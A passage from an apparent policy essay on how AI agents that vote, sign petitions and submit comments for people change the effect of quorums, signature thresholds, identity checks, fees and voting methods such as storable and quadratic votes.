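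Approval quorums above half keep their effect too. If everybody votes, an approval quorum of 60 percent is the same as a 60 percent supermajority, and the town's change would fail with 57.5 percent. Vorobyev and colleagues mention the voting rule for EU member states, under which a proposal needs the support of 55 percent of the states, representing 65 percent of the population. Such a rule is strict even when turnout is high. An organisation that expects nearly everyone to vote and wants to make change difficult would do better to adopt a supermajority openly than to keep a quorum that no longer has any effect.

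### A perfect boycott turns one quorum into another

Now suppose the opponents' agents coordinate perfectly. Let *Y* be the number of yes votes and *O* the number of opponents. The agents can cast any number of no votes from zero to *O*, and a tie counts as a defeat for the change. Under a participation quorum of *Q* votes, there are three possibilities:

- If *Y* is less than *Q*, the opponents all abstain. Turnout equals *Y*, which misses the quorum, and the change fails.
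- If *Y* is at least *Q* but no more than *O*, the opponents all vote, and the change fails because it has no majority.
- If *Y* is at least *Q* and more than *O*, the yes votes meet the quorum alone and outnumber any no votes the opponents can cast. The change passes whatever they do.

The change therefore passes only if the yes votes reach *Q* and outnumber the opponents. An approval quorum of *Q* sets the same conditions when every opponent votes.

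In the town, a participation quorum of 40 percent would in effect become an approval quorum of 40 percent. The proposal would need 40,000 yes votes but has only 30,000 supporters, so it could not pass even if the town debated it for a year and every supporter voted.

The proof assumes that opponents know how many yes votes there will be. People have to estimate this from polls, and if they boycott based on a bad estimate, they can let through a change they would have defeated by voting. Agents can watch a running tally and decide at the last minute whether to vote. An organisation that has to keep a participation quorum should therefore hide the tally until voting closes, which makes a boycott riskier again.

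In an early draft of their paper, Herrera and Mattozzi reached the same equivalence by another route, using a model of two campaigns that spend money to bring out voters. They call the participation quorum "sneakier" because it seems to require only a decent turnout but puts the same burden on the side that wants change as an approval quorum does. They suggest that a country that wants to protect existing laws should do so openly, with an approval quorum.

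Maniquet and Morelli show that adding a supermajority requirement to a participation quorum doesn't remove opponents' reason to stay away, because their votes can still complete the quorum.

### Choosing a new level for an approval quorum

Opponents can't defeat an approval quorum by boycotting the vote, but fewer supporters are needed to meet it once voting is effortless. When 60 percent of supporters voted, it took about 41,700 supporters to produce 25,000 yes votes. If all supporters vote through agents, it takes 25,000. If agents also guess for people with no view, a proposal may get 25,000 yes votes without having any real supporters.

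A designer who wants the rule to stay equally strict can adjust it:

*new quorum = old quorum × (supporters' turnout with agents ÷ supporters' turnout without)*

In the town, this gives a quorum of 25 × (100 ÷ 60), or about 42 percent. The change then fails when everyone with a view has an agent, just as it did when they voted by hand. If only 40 percent of supporters had voted by hand, the new quorum would be 62.5 percent. Members may be shocked by a quorum that high in their constitution, even though the old rule was just as strict in practice.

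Whether to raise the quorum depends on why it exists. Some organisations want to know that at least a quarter of their members support a change. For them, 25 percent is still the right number, and agents that report their owners' views correctly make the count more accurate. Others chose 25 percent because voting took effort, so getting that many votes was evidence of strong support. Raising the quorum makes it as hard to reach as before but does not restore that evidence, since 42,000 effortless votes can come from people who barely care.

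Adjusting the quorum level is also unfair while only some people have agents. If all of one proposal's supporters vote through agents, and supporters of another proposal vote by hand at the old rate of 60 percent, a 42 percent quorum requires about 42,000 supporters for the first proposal and about 69,000 for the second.

Small changes in turnout can matter when a vote is close to its threshold. Taiwan's 2025 proposal on a nuclear plant would have met its approval quorum with about 15 percent more yes votes, a much smaller increase than the one in the town.

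Approval quorums can also help uninformed voters, as long as most of them abstain. In an example from Maniquet and Morelli, 10 percent of the electorate always favours a reform. Another 5 percent know whether it is good, and 40 percent want it only if it is good but don't know whether it is. The rest don't care, and the approval quorum is 20 percent. If one in five of the uninformed vote yes and the others abstain, a good reform gets 23 percent and passes, while a bad one gets 18 percent and fails. If agents vote yes on a hunch for all of the uninformed, the reform passes either way, with 55 percent if it is good and 50 percent if it is bad.

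People seem unlikely to arrive at exactly one in five by themselves. Agents could do it with a random number generator, but they would need to know the size of every group.

### Thresholds that change with turnout or time

A rule can avoid a single cut-off by asking for a bigger majority when turnout is low. Polkadot, a blockchain network whose token holders vote on software changes and spending, used to have a rule of this kind, according to Polkadot Wiki's *Polkadot OpenGov*. One way to write such a rule is that a change passes if

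*no votes ÷ √turnout < yes votes ÷ √electorate*

where turnout is the number of votes cast. A change then needs about 65 percent of the votes at 30 percent turnout, 59 percent at 50 percent turnout and a bare majority if everyone votes. The town's change has 60 percent of the votes when people with a view vote at equal rates, so it would fail without agents and pass with them.

An extra no vote never helps a change pass under this formula, so opponents have no reason to boycott. The formula also has no cutoff at which a handful of ballots makes the vote valid. But the extra protection disappears as turnout rises, and agents can raise turnout without anyone thinking harder about the question.

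Polkadot now uses two thresholds that fall during the voting period. The first, which falls from 100 percent to 50, applies to approval, the percentage of yes votes among all yes and no votes. The second applies to support, the share of all tokens used to vote yes or abstain. A proposal has to stay above both thresholds for a set time, and if new no votes push it below either one, the waiting period starts over.

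Polkadot excludes votes against a proposal from its support count so that they can't push the proposal over the threshold and make it pass. Support therefore works much like an approval quorum, and opponents gain nothing by not voting.

Counting abstentions towards support becomes a weakness once agents vote. The Polkadot Wiki describes them as coming from voters who "consciously abstained", but an agent can abstain on behalf of someone who has never heard of the proposal. Suppose everyone in the town holds one token. If agents file abstentions for the 50,000 people with no view, support rises from 30 to 80 percent. An agent that abstains rather than guesses would then help the proposal almost as much as one that votes yes. The simplest remedy is to count only yes votes towards support, or to tell agents to file nothing when their owners have no view.

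The thresholds depend on the type of proposal. For changes to the network's core software, the support threshold is 48.2 percent at the end of the first day, 25 percent after two weeks and almost zero after four, according to Polkadot Wiki's *Polkadot OpenGov Origins*. If the town used these numbers, the change would have 18 percent support when people voted by hand and would reach the support threshold on about day 18. If agents voted for everyone who has a view, it would reach the threshold on about day 11. In both cases, the approval threshold would also have to fall to 60 percent before the change could pass.

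With a falling threshold, turnout usually affects when a proposal passes rather than whether it passes, which is less harmful. But near the end of the voting period a proposal needs hardly any support, and a few agents could pass it if nobody else was paying attention. On Polkadot's fast track for urgent proposals, the support threshold never falls below 5 percent, and a minimum like that is worth having on every track.

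*Programmable Participatory Governance* (Montenegro, 2026) proposes a participation quorum that rises with a proposal's estimated impact, but if everyone votes, turnout will meet any quorum.

A quorum can also depend on turnout in other votes. Herrera and Mattozzi list US states that set the quorum for a referendum as a share of turnout in a general election, such as 30 percent in Massachusetts and 35 percent in Nebraska. A DAO could require yes votes equal to half of its average turnout over the past year. If delegates raised that average from 12 to 60 percent, the quorum would rise from 6 to 30 percent without anyone amending the rules. The quorum would still lag behind a sudden increase in turnout, and it would be too strict for proposals whose supporters vote by hand.

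### A quorum as a guess about people who haven't voted

In *Optimal Dynamic Majority-Quorum Rules*, Bhatt, Gehrlein and Valkanova (2026) ask, without assuming a quorum, when an organisation has seen enough votes to stop. The organisation wants to do what most eligible people prefer, but it sees only the votes that have arrived, and waiting for more delays the decision. They find that it should stop once one side's lead is large enough, with the necessary lead depending on how many people have voted and how much time is left. This rule produces a quorum, which is the turnout at which the votes so far are enough to judge what the people who haven't voted prefer.

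The exact rule has no simple formula, but Bhatt and colleagues derive a close approximation:

*(lead² ÷ votes cast) × N ÷ (N − votes cast) ≥ the day's threshold*

Here *N* is the size of the electorate. The first part is large when the lead is too big to be explained by chance. The second part grows as fewer people remain who could overturn the lead. Each day's threshold depends on the risk of error the organisation will accept and on the usual pace of voting. It falls to zero at the deadline because no more votes can arrive.

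The rule, fitted to Polkadot's records, uses an electorate of 496 accounts, an expected turnout of 159 and an error tolerance of 2 percent. If 95 accounts have voted by day 11, the vote ends early only with a split of at least 71 to 24. If the total is still 95 on day 20, a split of 60 to 35 is enough.

To test the rule, Bhatt and colleagues fitted it to the earlier half of the referendums and replayed the 466 in the later half. The median decision came on day 11 of 28, when 60 percent of that referendum's eventual voters had voted. That saved 15 days compared with Polkadot's existing system. The early result differed from the majority at the deadline in 1.7 percent of referendums. A tolerance of 5 percent saved 20 days, but the result differed in 5.2 percent of referendums.

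The test compares the rule's results with the majority of accounts that had voted by the deadline. Polkadot's actual decisions give more weight to people with more tokens and differ from the account majority about 17 percent of the time. The test also can't show what people who never vote would have wanted. Bhatt and colleagues set the electorate at 496 because that was the highest turnout in the earlier half, so the rule's conclusions are more about late voters than about people who never vote.

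The rule assumes that when people vote is unrelated to how they vote. Agents don't necessarily violate this assumption. If they make both sides vote sooner by the same amount, the early votes are still a fair sample, and the organisation can recalibrate the rule and decide faster.

The result changes if mainly one side has agents. Suppose 200 of the 496 accounts will eventually vote, 95 in favour and 105 against. If everyone votes by hand at Polkadot's usual pace, the tally after one day is about 10 to 11 and voting continues. If all the supporters use agents that vote immediately, the tally is 95 to 11. The left side of the formula is then about 85, which exceeds that day's threshold of about 73. Voting ends and the change passes, although it would have lost by ten votes at the deadline.

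According to the formula, a mistake was extremely unlikely. But the formula accounts only for chance, and the early lead came from a difference in speed.

Bhatt and colleagues argue that both sides would probably adjust their timing in the same way, because the rule can end a vote in either direction. That is a reasonable argument about incentives, but it doesn't cover a case where one side has better software. They propose experiments to check whether supporters and opponents arrive at the same pace. An organisation can start by comparing the yes share on the first day with the final yes share across many of its own past votes. It would have to repeat the check whenever a popular new agent appeared.

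They also suggest inviting randomly chosen groups to vote one after another, so that the order of voting can't depend on people's views. This fixes the timing problem but not unequal turnout. Suppose the town invites 1,000 people at random, including 300 supporters and 200 opponents of the change. If all the opponents have agents that vote for them, and 60 percent of the supporters vote by hand, the group votes 200 to 180 against the change. Later groups would be skewed in the same way.

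Some rules directly favor early voters. Bhatt and colleagues note that in elections for Arbitrum's Security Council, late votes lose weight until they count for nothing at the deadline. An agent can easily vote on the first day, so a rule like this gives the agent's owner more influence than someone who takes two weeks to read about the candidates.

### Signature thresholds

A petition or initiative that reaches its signature threshold usually gets a debate or a vote rather than a change in the law. A mistake is therefore less serious than in a binding vote, but mistakes can add up because one person can sign any number of petitions and a parliament has limited time for debates.

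*The AI Democracy Dilemma* describes a fictional 2029 campaign in which AI drafts an initiative and organises signature collection in days, work that used to take activists years. It recommends AI watermarks, public-interest AI platforms and independent audits of algorithms. An authority could also change the threshold.

Suppose a town of 100,000 people holds a vote on any proposal with 1,000 signatures, and 5 percent of a proposal's supporters used to sign. A proposal then needed 20,000 supporters. If agents raise the signing rate to 40 percent, 2,500 supporters are enough. The town could raise the threshold to 8,000 signatures, which brings the requirement back to 20,000 supporters, but only for proposals whose supporters have agents. A proposal whose supporters still sign by hand at the old rate would need 160,000 of them, more than the town's population.

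A higher threshold also does little if agents sign everything their owners would mildly approve of. Many harmless ideas have 8,000 mild supporters in a town that size, and all of those ideas would qualify.

Indexing the threshold to recent volume saves the authority from having to estimate how many people use agents. The details matter, because people can manipulate the index:

- **The average number of signatures per petition.** Suppose 100 petitions have 200 signatures each. One more petition with 20,000 signatures from agents nearly doubles the average, and with it next year's threshold for everyone else.
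- **The median.** One huge petition barely moves it, but a flood of petitions with a single signature each would drag it down to one.
- **The count of a high-ranking petition**, such as last year's twentieth most signed. Tiny petitions don't affect it, and raising it takes a lot of signatures on several petitions at once.

The high-ranking petition is the best of the three. It also ties the threshold to the number of debates the authority can hold. If the authority has time for 20 debates a year, the number of signatures on last year's twentieth-ranked petition is a sensible estimate for the threshold.

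An authority could go further and take the 20 most signed petitions each year, instead of requiring a fixed number of signatures. If agents multiplied every petition's signatures by eight, the same 20 would win. Polkadot once had a strict version of this rule, in which only the most endorsed proposal moved on to a vote. According to the Polkadot Wiki, the drawbacks were that nobody knew how long a proposal would have to wait and that endorsers couldn't withdraw their deposits in the meantime. Polkadot now lets any proposal go to a vote eventually if someone pays a refundable deposit and there is room on its track. A yearly or monthly deadline would avoid most of the waiting, but organisers would no longer know in advance how many signatures they need.

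Indexing and ranking both adjust for the average increase in signatures, so a petition whose supporters sign without agents falls behind even if its support hasn't changed. An authority could reserve some places for petitions signed on paper, though this would also favour groups that can pay people to collect signatures.

### Which rules to keep

For a binding vote that needs a quorum, an approval quorum is the best choice and a participation quorum is the worst. A majority requirement that falls as turnout rises is nearly as good as an approval quorum, and may be better where members dislike a sudden cut-off, but it is harder to explain. The table lists the binding rules from best to worst, followed by the two that serve other purposes. All of them depend on each vote or signature belonging to a real, eligible person, which requires a separate identity check.

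| Rule | Verdict | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Approval quorum | Keep, and reconsider the level | Agents don't vote yes for people with no view |
| Larger majority at low turnout | Keep where members can follow the formula | High turnout reflects real views, not guesses |
| Support threshold that falls over time | Keep, with a minimum that never reaches zero | Abstentions by agents don't count as support |
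| Rejection quorum | Keep for challenges to existing laws | Both sides have similar access to agents |
| Participation quorum | Replace | Opponents don't coordinate, which agents make easy |
| Ending a vote early on a large lead | Use only for decisions that are easy to reverse | Both sides vote at the same pace and the same rate |
| Signature threshold | Index it to a high-ranking petition, or take the top few | Agents are spread evenly across causes |

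An organisation that can't replace its participation quorum, perhaps because the quorum is in its constitution, can limit the damage by lowering it. If the town lowered its quorum to 25 percent and all 30,000 supporters voted, they would meet it on their own, and a boycott by the opponents would achieve nothing.

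## Restoring a cost or a limit on participation

An approval quorum of 25,000 yes votes offers little protection if one person can cast 500 of them. Besides adjusting its thresholds, an organisation can change what it requires of people before accepting a vote, signature or comment. It can check their identity, charge a fee, make them turn up in person or ask whether AI wrote the text.

Governments have tried several of these measures. They responded in 56 percent of the 84 suspected AI surges that Schmitz and colleagues collected. They made submitting harder in 14 cases and introduced AI tools to help with the extra work in 21. The responses appear to have worked so far, although Schmitz and colleagues didn't measure their success.

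Most of these governments were trying to reduce a workload, not to make a count informative again. If a fee halves the number of letters about a bypass, the council has half as much to read but may know no more than before about how residents feel.

### One entry per person

If everyone has to prove who they are and can take part only once, a count can't exceed the number of eligible people. The college student who apparently sent the FCC 7.7 million comments on net neutrality would have counted once. Washington's list of sign-ins on the income tax bill, where one name appeared 100 times, would have repeated a name only if different people shared it.

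More than 100 jurisdictions have some form of digital identity system, according to Schmitz and colleagues, and in Denmark, Estonia, Singapore and South Korea it is mandatory. They recommend connecting these systems to the most exposed services. A service can then automatically enforce a limit per person and fill in details the government already has, which makes it easier for honest users to use. Researchers still need to study how well this prevents surges.

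Authorities without such a check have used cruder ones. During a consultation on Japan's energy plan, officials blocked submissions by internet address. The same measure in New Mexico could have stopped most of the 4,700 comments on the data centre that came from 17 addresses. It would have done little about the 10,000 form letters on the other side, which came from about 9,000 addresses. Blocking by address can also shut out people who share a connection, such as public library users.

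In November 2024, Richard Revesz, then head of the White House office that reviews regulations, said that Regulations.gov used reCAPTCHA, a test meant to tell people from software, as a safeguard. Schmitz and colleagues report that such tests no longer reliably identify human visitors. Even a perfect test would show only that a human was present, and wouldn't stop the same person from coming back 500 times.

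A proper identity check has limits too. If 30,000 verified residents sign a petition through their agents, the council knows that 30,000 residents signed, but not whether any of them would have made even a small effort to sign. Limiting the number of entries also doesn't limit their length. Some of the letters in Germany's surge of social court cases ran to more than 4,000 pages, and even one letter of that size per person would be a lot to read. Some people also have good reasons not to give their names, such as a nurse who wants to comment on safety at her own hospital.

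### Proving personhood without giving a name

A **personhood credential** is meant to solve the nurse's problem. It is a digital proof that its holder is a real person, and a different person from every other holder, without revealing who she is. For a petition, it could work like this:

1. An issuer, such as a government office, checks that the nurse is a real person who doesn't already have a credential. It then certifies a secret number that never leaves her phone.
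2. When she signs, her phone sends the petition site a mathematical proof that it holds a certified number. The proof doesn't reveal the number.
3. The phone also scrambles the secret number together with the petition's name to produce a code:

*code = scramble(secret number, petition name)*

4. The site accepts the signature only if the code isn't already on its list.

The same number and petition always give the same code, so a signer can't sign twice. The same number gives a code that looks unrelated for another petition, so nobody can work out which petitions she has signed by comparing the lists. All this depends on the issuer, because if it carelessly gives someone two credentials, she can sign everything twice without any site noticing. A town would also need the issuer to certify that each signer lives there.

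The credential still doesn't show that she made the choice. An agent with access to her phone could use it to sign petitions she has never heard of. In the clubhouse vote, all 520 yes votes from delegates whose owners never replied would have passed the check, because each belonged to a real member. People could also rent out their credentials. A campaign could get 3,000 valid signatures for €15,000 by paying each holder €5. Asking for a fingerprint each time would show that the holder was there, but people often approve things on their phones without reading them.

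Anonymity also makes a count harder to audit. An auditor who suspects false entries can normally contact a random sample of the people named and ask whether they agreed. If the list contains only codes, she can't contact anyone. The site could collect contact details in confidence, but then it would hold the identifying information that the credential was supposed to make unnecessary.

### Fees, trips and delays

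Identity checks leave participation almost as easy as before, while a fee adds a cost. Australia's government has considered bringing back fees for freedom of information requests, citing a wave of AI-generated submissions. Opposition and crossbench politicians called the changes "undemocratic", according to the headline of a 2025 Guardian article cited by Schmitz and colleagues. The proposed fee was a response to workload, since nobody counts information requests to find out what the public wants.

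When participants are counted, a fee selects people by how much they care relative to how much money they have. A €10 fee is 40 minutes' pay for someone who earns €15 an hour and 6 minutes' pay for someone who earns €100. If both judge the fee by how long they must work to earn it, the lower earner has to care nearly seven times as much before she will pay it.

Even tiny charges may change who takes part. When some municipalities in Bern began paying the postage on ballots, which was less than a franc, turnout rose and relative support for social democrats and environmentalists fell. If the postage had mainly been keeping poor left-wing voters away, one would expect that support to have risen, so a designer shouldn't assume she can predict whom a charge will exclude.

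A fee also may not stop the senders it should. At a dollar per comment, the student would have needed $7.7 million, which would surely have ended the project. But the broadband companies behind another 8.5 million comments to the FCC could still have afforded to send many.

In-person steps, such as voting at a polling station, take time instead of money, and software can't attend in someone's place. Swiss turnout rose by about 5 percentage points when cantons let people vote by post, so requiring everyone to vote in person again could plausibly lower it by about as much. Some of the lost voters would be people who didn't care much, but others would be carers, shift workers and people who can't easily leave the house.

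A waiting period that tests a person's patience is no burden to an agent. Suppose a petition site asks people to confirm their signatures after a week. Some who signed on a whim will forget, which is useful, but an agent that tracks deadlines will confirm on time. Locking up participants' money during the wait makes waiting costly again. Polkadot's old endorsement system did this with token deposits, though locking up a few tokens is little burden for someone who owns many.

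Some measures put the burden on organisers instead of individuals. In the Netherlands, where objections to property tax valuations had surged, a narrow reform stopped intermediaries from collecting fees on certain types of request. Owners can still object, but a company has less reason to file objections for thousands of them. An agency that accepts comments in bulk could charge the campaign for each batch. The campaign might then tell its members' agents to submit comments one at a time to avoid the charge, so the charge would work best together with an identity check.

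### Labels for AI-written text

Labels give the reader information without restoring a cost or a limit. The EPA already labels some records as mass comment campaigns and posts one representative letter for thousands of identical ones. Marcum and Haddad (2026) found in *GSA Closed the Comment Count Loophole on Regulations.gov* that the agency had posted 47 such records on a rule about which waters federal law protects, whose comment period closed in October 2026. The site showed 121,798 comments received but only 2,095 posted, a gap that might confuse readers without the labels.

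Staff can recognise a form letter by comparing it with the others, but they can't identify AI-written text this way, so labelling it depends on a detector or on the sender's honesty. Suppose a comment form has a box to tick if AI helped. A forger will leave it empty, while a resident who used a chatbot to correct her English ticks it. If officials then take labelled comments less seriously, honest people will learn to leave the box empty too.

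Deciding what the label should cover is also hard. A bill before Congress defines a computer-generated comment as one whose "substance" comes primarily from software. It is unclear whether that includes a two-page comment that a chatbot wrote from three facts a resident gave it about her flooded cellar. Once most comments involve some AI, officials will learn very little from a label that appears on nearly all of them.

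### Rules and proposals in the United States

The Administrative Conference's recommendation on mass, computer-generated and falsely attributed comments dates from June 2021, before ChatGPT was released. It offers "best practices" and guidance on processing technology, according to the Free State Foundation (2021), a think tank whose president is a senior fellow of the Conference. Agencies don't have to follow it. The Yale Journal on Regulation's *ACUS Update* (2026) reports that the Conference advertised in April 2026 for consultants to study how agencies receive, analyse and answer comments, including with AI, and that its members will take up the results in December 2027 or June 2028.

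President Biden had asked the White House to consider guidance or tools for the same three kinds of comments. In November 2024, Revesz described mostly tools. One agency had used software that groups duplicates and had reduced 300,000 comments to 30,000 distinct ones. The government was adding checks to the submission form, and an informal working group of officials was sharing tips for handling false attribution. None of these measures set a binding rule for how to treat an AI-written comment.

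Representative Clay Higgins, a Louisiana Republican, introduced the *Comment Integrity and Management Act* (H.R. 9643) in July 2026. The bill would require agencies to verify "to the greatest extent possible" that a human being submitted each electronic comment, label mass comments, and publish a policy on how they handle mass and computer-generated comments. Congress's audit office would report within two years on how to identify computer-generated comments, which suggests that the drafters don't think anyone can do it reliably yet.

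As introduced, the bill also let agencies post a single copy of a mass comment if they stated how many copies they had received. The committee chairman's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9643* (2026) omits that option. Under both texts, agencies could still decide how to take mass comments into account.

The House Oversight Committee approved an amended version by 24 votes to 19 on 22 July 2026, the last action recorded by LegiScan, a bill-tracking service. Republicans cast all the votes in favour and Democrats all the votes against, according to Legis1. Higgins said he had changed the text to meet Democrats' concerns and that "no one should oppose this bill", according to the committee's *Markup Wrap Up* (2026). The bill lapses if it doesn't become law before this Congress ends in January 2027.

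The bill's main weakness is its test. A resident might fail it because her agent submitted an objection she had read and approved, while someone who types 50 comments under stolen names would pass. A better test would be whether the named person agreed to the comment.

### When agencies use AI to read comments

Agencies that can't limit how many comments they receive can try to process them faster. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention uses generative AI to judge whether each commenter supports, opposes or is neutral about a proposed rule, according to the Society of Environmental Journalists' *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies*. The Department of Transportation uses AI agents to categorise comments and detect their sentiment. DOGE, the Trump administration's cost-cutting team, proposed using AI to help repeal half of all federal regulations and to automate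 the analysis of comments, saving "93% of Man Hours", according to an article in the Yale Journal on Regulation.

The legal objection is that the Administrative Procedure Act requires an agency to consider the comments and reach a reasoned decision. Government Executive's *AI's growing role in rulemaking raises new transparency questions* (2026) reports concerns that AI could make decisions harder to explain and defend. If a model set a comment aside, officials may not be able to tell a court why. The National Student Legal Defense Network has filed a complaint alleging that the Education Department appears to have used AI to review and answer comments.

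In *Don't Believe the Hype*, a memo for the advocacy group Public Citizen, Skerry (2026) opposes any use of AI in writing regulations. She quotes the legal writer Tara Aida, who suggests that the law may be wrong to treat "the written word as a proxy for intellectual engagement". A detailed written response used to be decent evidence that somebody at the agency had read the comments, because it was difficult to write one without reading them. AI weakens that evidence, just as it makes a long letter from a member of the public weaker evidence of engagement.

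The objection is much stronger against some uses than others. Contractors have sorted comments for agencies for years, and few people would want a judge to strike down a rule because software grouped identical letters. Using software to decide which comments matter is riskier. Suppose 200 of 30,000 distinct comments each raise a significant issue that no other comment raises, and a tool finds 95 percent of them. It misses ten, and a court could fault the agency for ignoring any one of these. Checking a random 600 of the comments the tool set aside would have less than a one-in-five chance of finding any of the ten.

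The agency could instead let software remove the duplicates and have people read the rest. At three minutes per comment, ten people could read 30,000 comments in about four weeks. AI could then look for issues they had overlooked.

Sorting comments into support and opposition produces a tally, which has no legal force and which agents can easily inflate. Officials shouldn't rely on that tally even if the tool sorts comments accurately.

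### Who loses from a limit, and who loses without one

Making participation harder tends to deter people who are poor or less comfortable with computers. Schmitz and colleagues worry that governments will do it anyway, because it is often the only response available once a surge has started. Free Press' *Pro-Democracy Groups and Leaders Urge Federal Agencies Not to Silence Public* argues that mass comments are especially important for communities of colour, which are more likely to suffer from harmful policy changes. But the same statement condemns the broadband industry for flooding the FCC with millions of paid-for comments. Allowing unlimited comments is also unequal, since it favours whoever can afford to produce the most.

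Suppose 1,000 poorer and 1,000 better-off residents would each email the council about a road, and a developer's campaign can generate 20,000 emails. An identity check would limit the campaign to the 500 real people willing to put their names to it, but would also exclude the 10 percent of poorer residents and 2 percent of better-off residents who lack the right documents. A €10 fee per email without an identity check would leave 200 poorer and 700 better-off residents, while the campaign would spend €20,000, enough for 2,000 emails.

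| Rule | Poorer residents | Better-off residents | Campaign | Poorer residents' share of all emails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 1,000 | 1,000 | 20,000 | 5% |
| One per verified person | 900 | 980 | 500 | 38% |
| €10 fee | 200 | 700 | 2,000 | 7% |

The identity check stops 100 poorer residents from emailing, which is a real loss, but the remaining residents send a far larger share of the emails. The fee stops 800 residents, and the campaign still sends more than two thirds of the emails. The figures would be less extreme with a poorer campaign or a smaller fee, but a fee hurts the campaign less than the residents only if it is very badly matched to the campaign's budget.

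All this matters only if the council counts emails. If it reads them for their arguments, the 20,000 automated ones are just a nuisance, since software can group them, and the identity check would exclude 120 people for very little benefit.

### Choosing a measure

The right measure therefore depends on what the organisation does with the entries.

When an institution counts participants, as in a ballot or a petition with a signature threshold, it should check identity and allow one entry per person. It should also offer people who can't use the digital system another way to prove eligibility, such as a visit to a local office. If it needs to know how strongly people feel, it should measure that directly, for example by giving each person a fixed number of votes to distribute, instead of making participation harder.

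An institution should avoid charging fees where people have a right to take part or get an answer, as when they vote, object to a plan that affects their home, ask for public records or apply for benefits. Many jurisdictions already prohibit fees in these cases. Limits on length and bulk submission reduce the workload and do less harm than fees.

Where only arguments matter, as in federal rulemaking, an agency should stop reporting the total number of comments. Until September 2026, anyone who attached a file to a comment on Regulations.gov could state how many people it represented, up to 999,999, and the site added that number to the total. Marcum and Haddad tested this on a proposal from the Bureau of Land Management, and the count went from 310 to more than a million by the next day. Reporters had cited 500,000 comments on a proposed change to federal grant rules as a sign of public interest,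 when the agency had posted 164,654. The government has since removed the option to enter a number but hasn't corrected the old totals, so a maintenance order for a single aircraft model still shows 656,575 comments received and four posted.

A reasonable argument for keeping totals is that an agency could otherwise hide how many people objected. The Administrative Conference wants any total to include identical comments. In a speech reproduced in Vote Smart's *Comment Integrity and Management Act of 2024*, a supporter of a 2024 version of the House bill stressed that agencies would still have to post the number of comments received. An agency can meet this concern by publishing the comments, so that anyone can count them and explain their method. Campaigns will still announce their own figures, and reporters can ask them how many of the people counted knew they had commented.

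## Measuring strength of feeling without relying on effort

An agency that only needs the arguments in public comments can stop counting the comments. But a town choosing between a car park and a playground still needs a vote, and when voting takes no effort, mild and strong preferences get equal weight.

The town can learn more by giving everyone the same few votes to spread over several questions. A vote used on the playground is one fewer for the library, so how people divide their votes reveals something about their priorities, even if an agent casts the votes. The town can also choose at random whom to ask, so that nobody gains by sending more answers.

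### Saving votes for what matters most

Storable votes, a method developed by the economist Alessandra Casella, let people save votes for questions they care about. Suppose a committee member gets one vote at each of three meetings. The first two are about the colour of a fence and the date of a party, and the third is about closing the nursery her children attend. If she saves her first two votes, she can cast three at the third meeting. An agent could easily vote for her at all three, but then she would have only one vote on the nursery.

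*An Experimental Study of Storable Votes*, by Casella, Gelman and Palfrey, found that people in a laboratory test cast more votes on the decisions that mattered more to them. Participants didn't follow the best strategy exactly, but the total benefit came very close to what the theory predicts.

In *A simple scheme to improve the efficiency of referenda*, Casella and Gelman (2008) propose a simpler version for referendums held on the same day. Each person gets one ordinary vote per question, plus a single bonus vote to add to any one question. Suppose 60 people mildly prefer the car park and 40 would hate to lose the playground. If 35 of the 40 use their bonus vote on this question and 10 of the 60 do, the playground wins by 75 votes to 70.

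If a bonus vote counts the same as an ordinary one, it can at most double a side's votes. So when everyone votes, a minority of less than a third cannot win. This limit may reassure designers who dislike Krishna and Morgan's result that 10 percent of the electorate can defeat the other 90 percent when voting takes effort.

Casella and Gelman find that bonus votes help most when one side cares more on average. If a large electorate is evenly split, an ordinary majority vote is close to a coin toss, but with bonus votes the side that cares more will usually win. When both sides care equally on average, the gain shrinks towards zero as the electorate grows. A bonus vote that counts for too much can do harm, because it makes the results of the other questions more random. Giving people several bonus votes may not help, since they often do best to put them all on one question.

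Casella, Ehrenberg and colleagues (2008), in *Protecting Minorities in Binary Elections*, used survey answers to estimate the effects of a bonus vote. When the minority felt particularly strongly, it won at least one contest 15 to 30 percent of the time, and the total benefit rose in 85 to 95 percent of those cases.

### Paying more for each extra vote

A bonus vote shows a person's top priority but not how far ahead of the others it is. **Quadratic voting** gives a finer measure by letting people spend credits on votes, with *v* votes on a question requiring *v*² credits. The first vote requires 1 credit, the second another 3 and the third another 5, so ten votes require 100 credits.

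People should keep buying votes until the next one costs more than it is worth to them. What a vote is worth depends on how much they care and how likely the vote is to change the result. The last of *v* votes costs about 2*v* credits, so

*2 × votes bought ≈ intensity × effect of one vote on the result*

If a vote is worth 4 credits to someone, she buys two, because the third would cost 5. If her neighbour cares three times as much, a vote is worth 12 credits to him and he buys six. The number of votes each person buys is then proportional to how strongly they feel, and the side with more at stake in total gets more votes.

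Other pricing rules don't have this property. If every vote cost the same, anyone who thought a vote was worth the price would keep buying. If *v* votes cost *v*³ credits, someone who cared four times as much would buy only twice as many votes.

Lalley and Weyl (2014) prove in *Nash Equilibria for Quadratic Voting* that the result approaches the one with the largest total benefit as the electorate grows. Their theorem covers a single yes-or-no question on which people buy votes with money. Each person acts alone and knows her own stake, but only the distribution of other people's stakes. The stakes must be independent and have an upper limit, and the outcome must change gradually around a tie.

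The proof is harder than the argument above because a vote doesn't have the same effect for everyone. When one side has more at stake on average, a single person with an extreme stake on the other side may buy enough votes to overturn the result. The chance of such a person existing is roughly inversely proportional to the size of the electorate.

Selling votes for money favours the rich, so a town would more likely give everyone an equal number of credits to spend on several questions. *Fixed-budget and Multiple-issue Quadratic Voting* (2024) studies this version, which Lalley and Weyl's theorem doesn't cover. Suppose a resident has 100 credits and cares about a bypass and a library in the ratio of 4 to 3. If her votes are equally likely to matter on both, she does best to buy 8 votes on the bypass for 64 credits and 6 on the library for 36.

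But a neighbour who cares ten times as much about both questions also buys 8 votes on one and 6 on the other. With equal budgets, votes show which questions matter most to each person, but not which people care most overall. The bonus vote has the same limitation. Putting questions that affect different groups on the same ballot helps, because nearly everyone then has something important to vote on.

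### A test on four California propositions

Casella and Sanchez (2017), in *Democracy and Intensity of Preferences*, tested bonus votes and quadratic voting on real issues. They asked 647 Californians, recruited online, about four propositions that campaigners were preparing for the 2016 ballot, on bilingual education, immigration checks, teachers' tenure and public borrowing. Each participant divided 100 points among the four to show how important each one was to them. Half then got a bonus vote. The other half used a simplified form of quadratic voting, in which they could vote on all four propositions or cast fewer but heavier votes, down to one vote that counted double.

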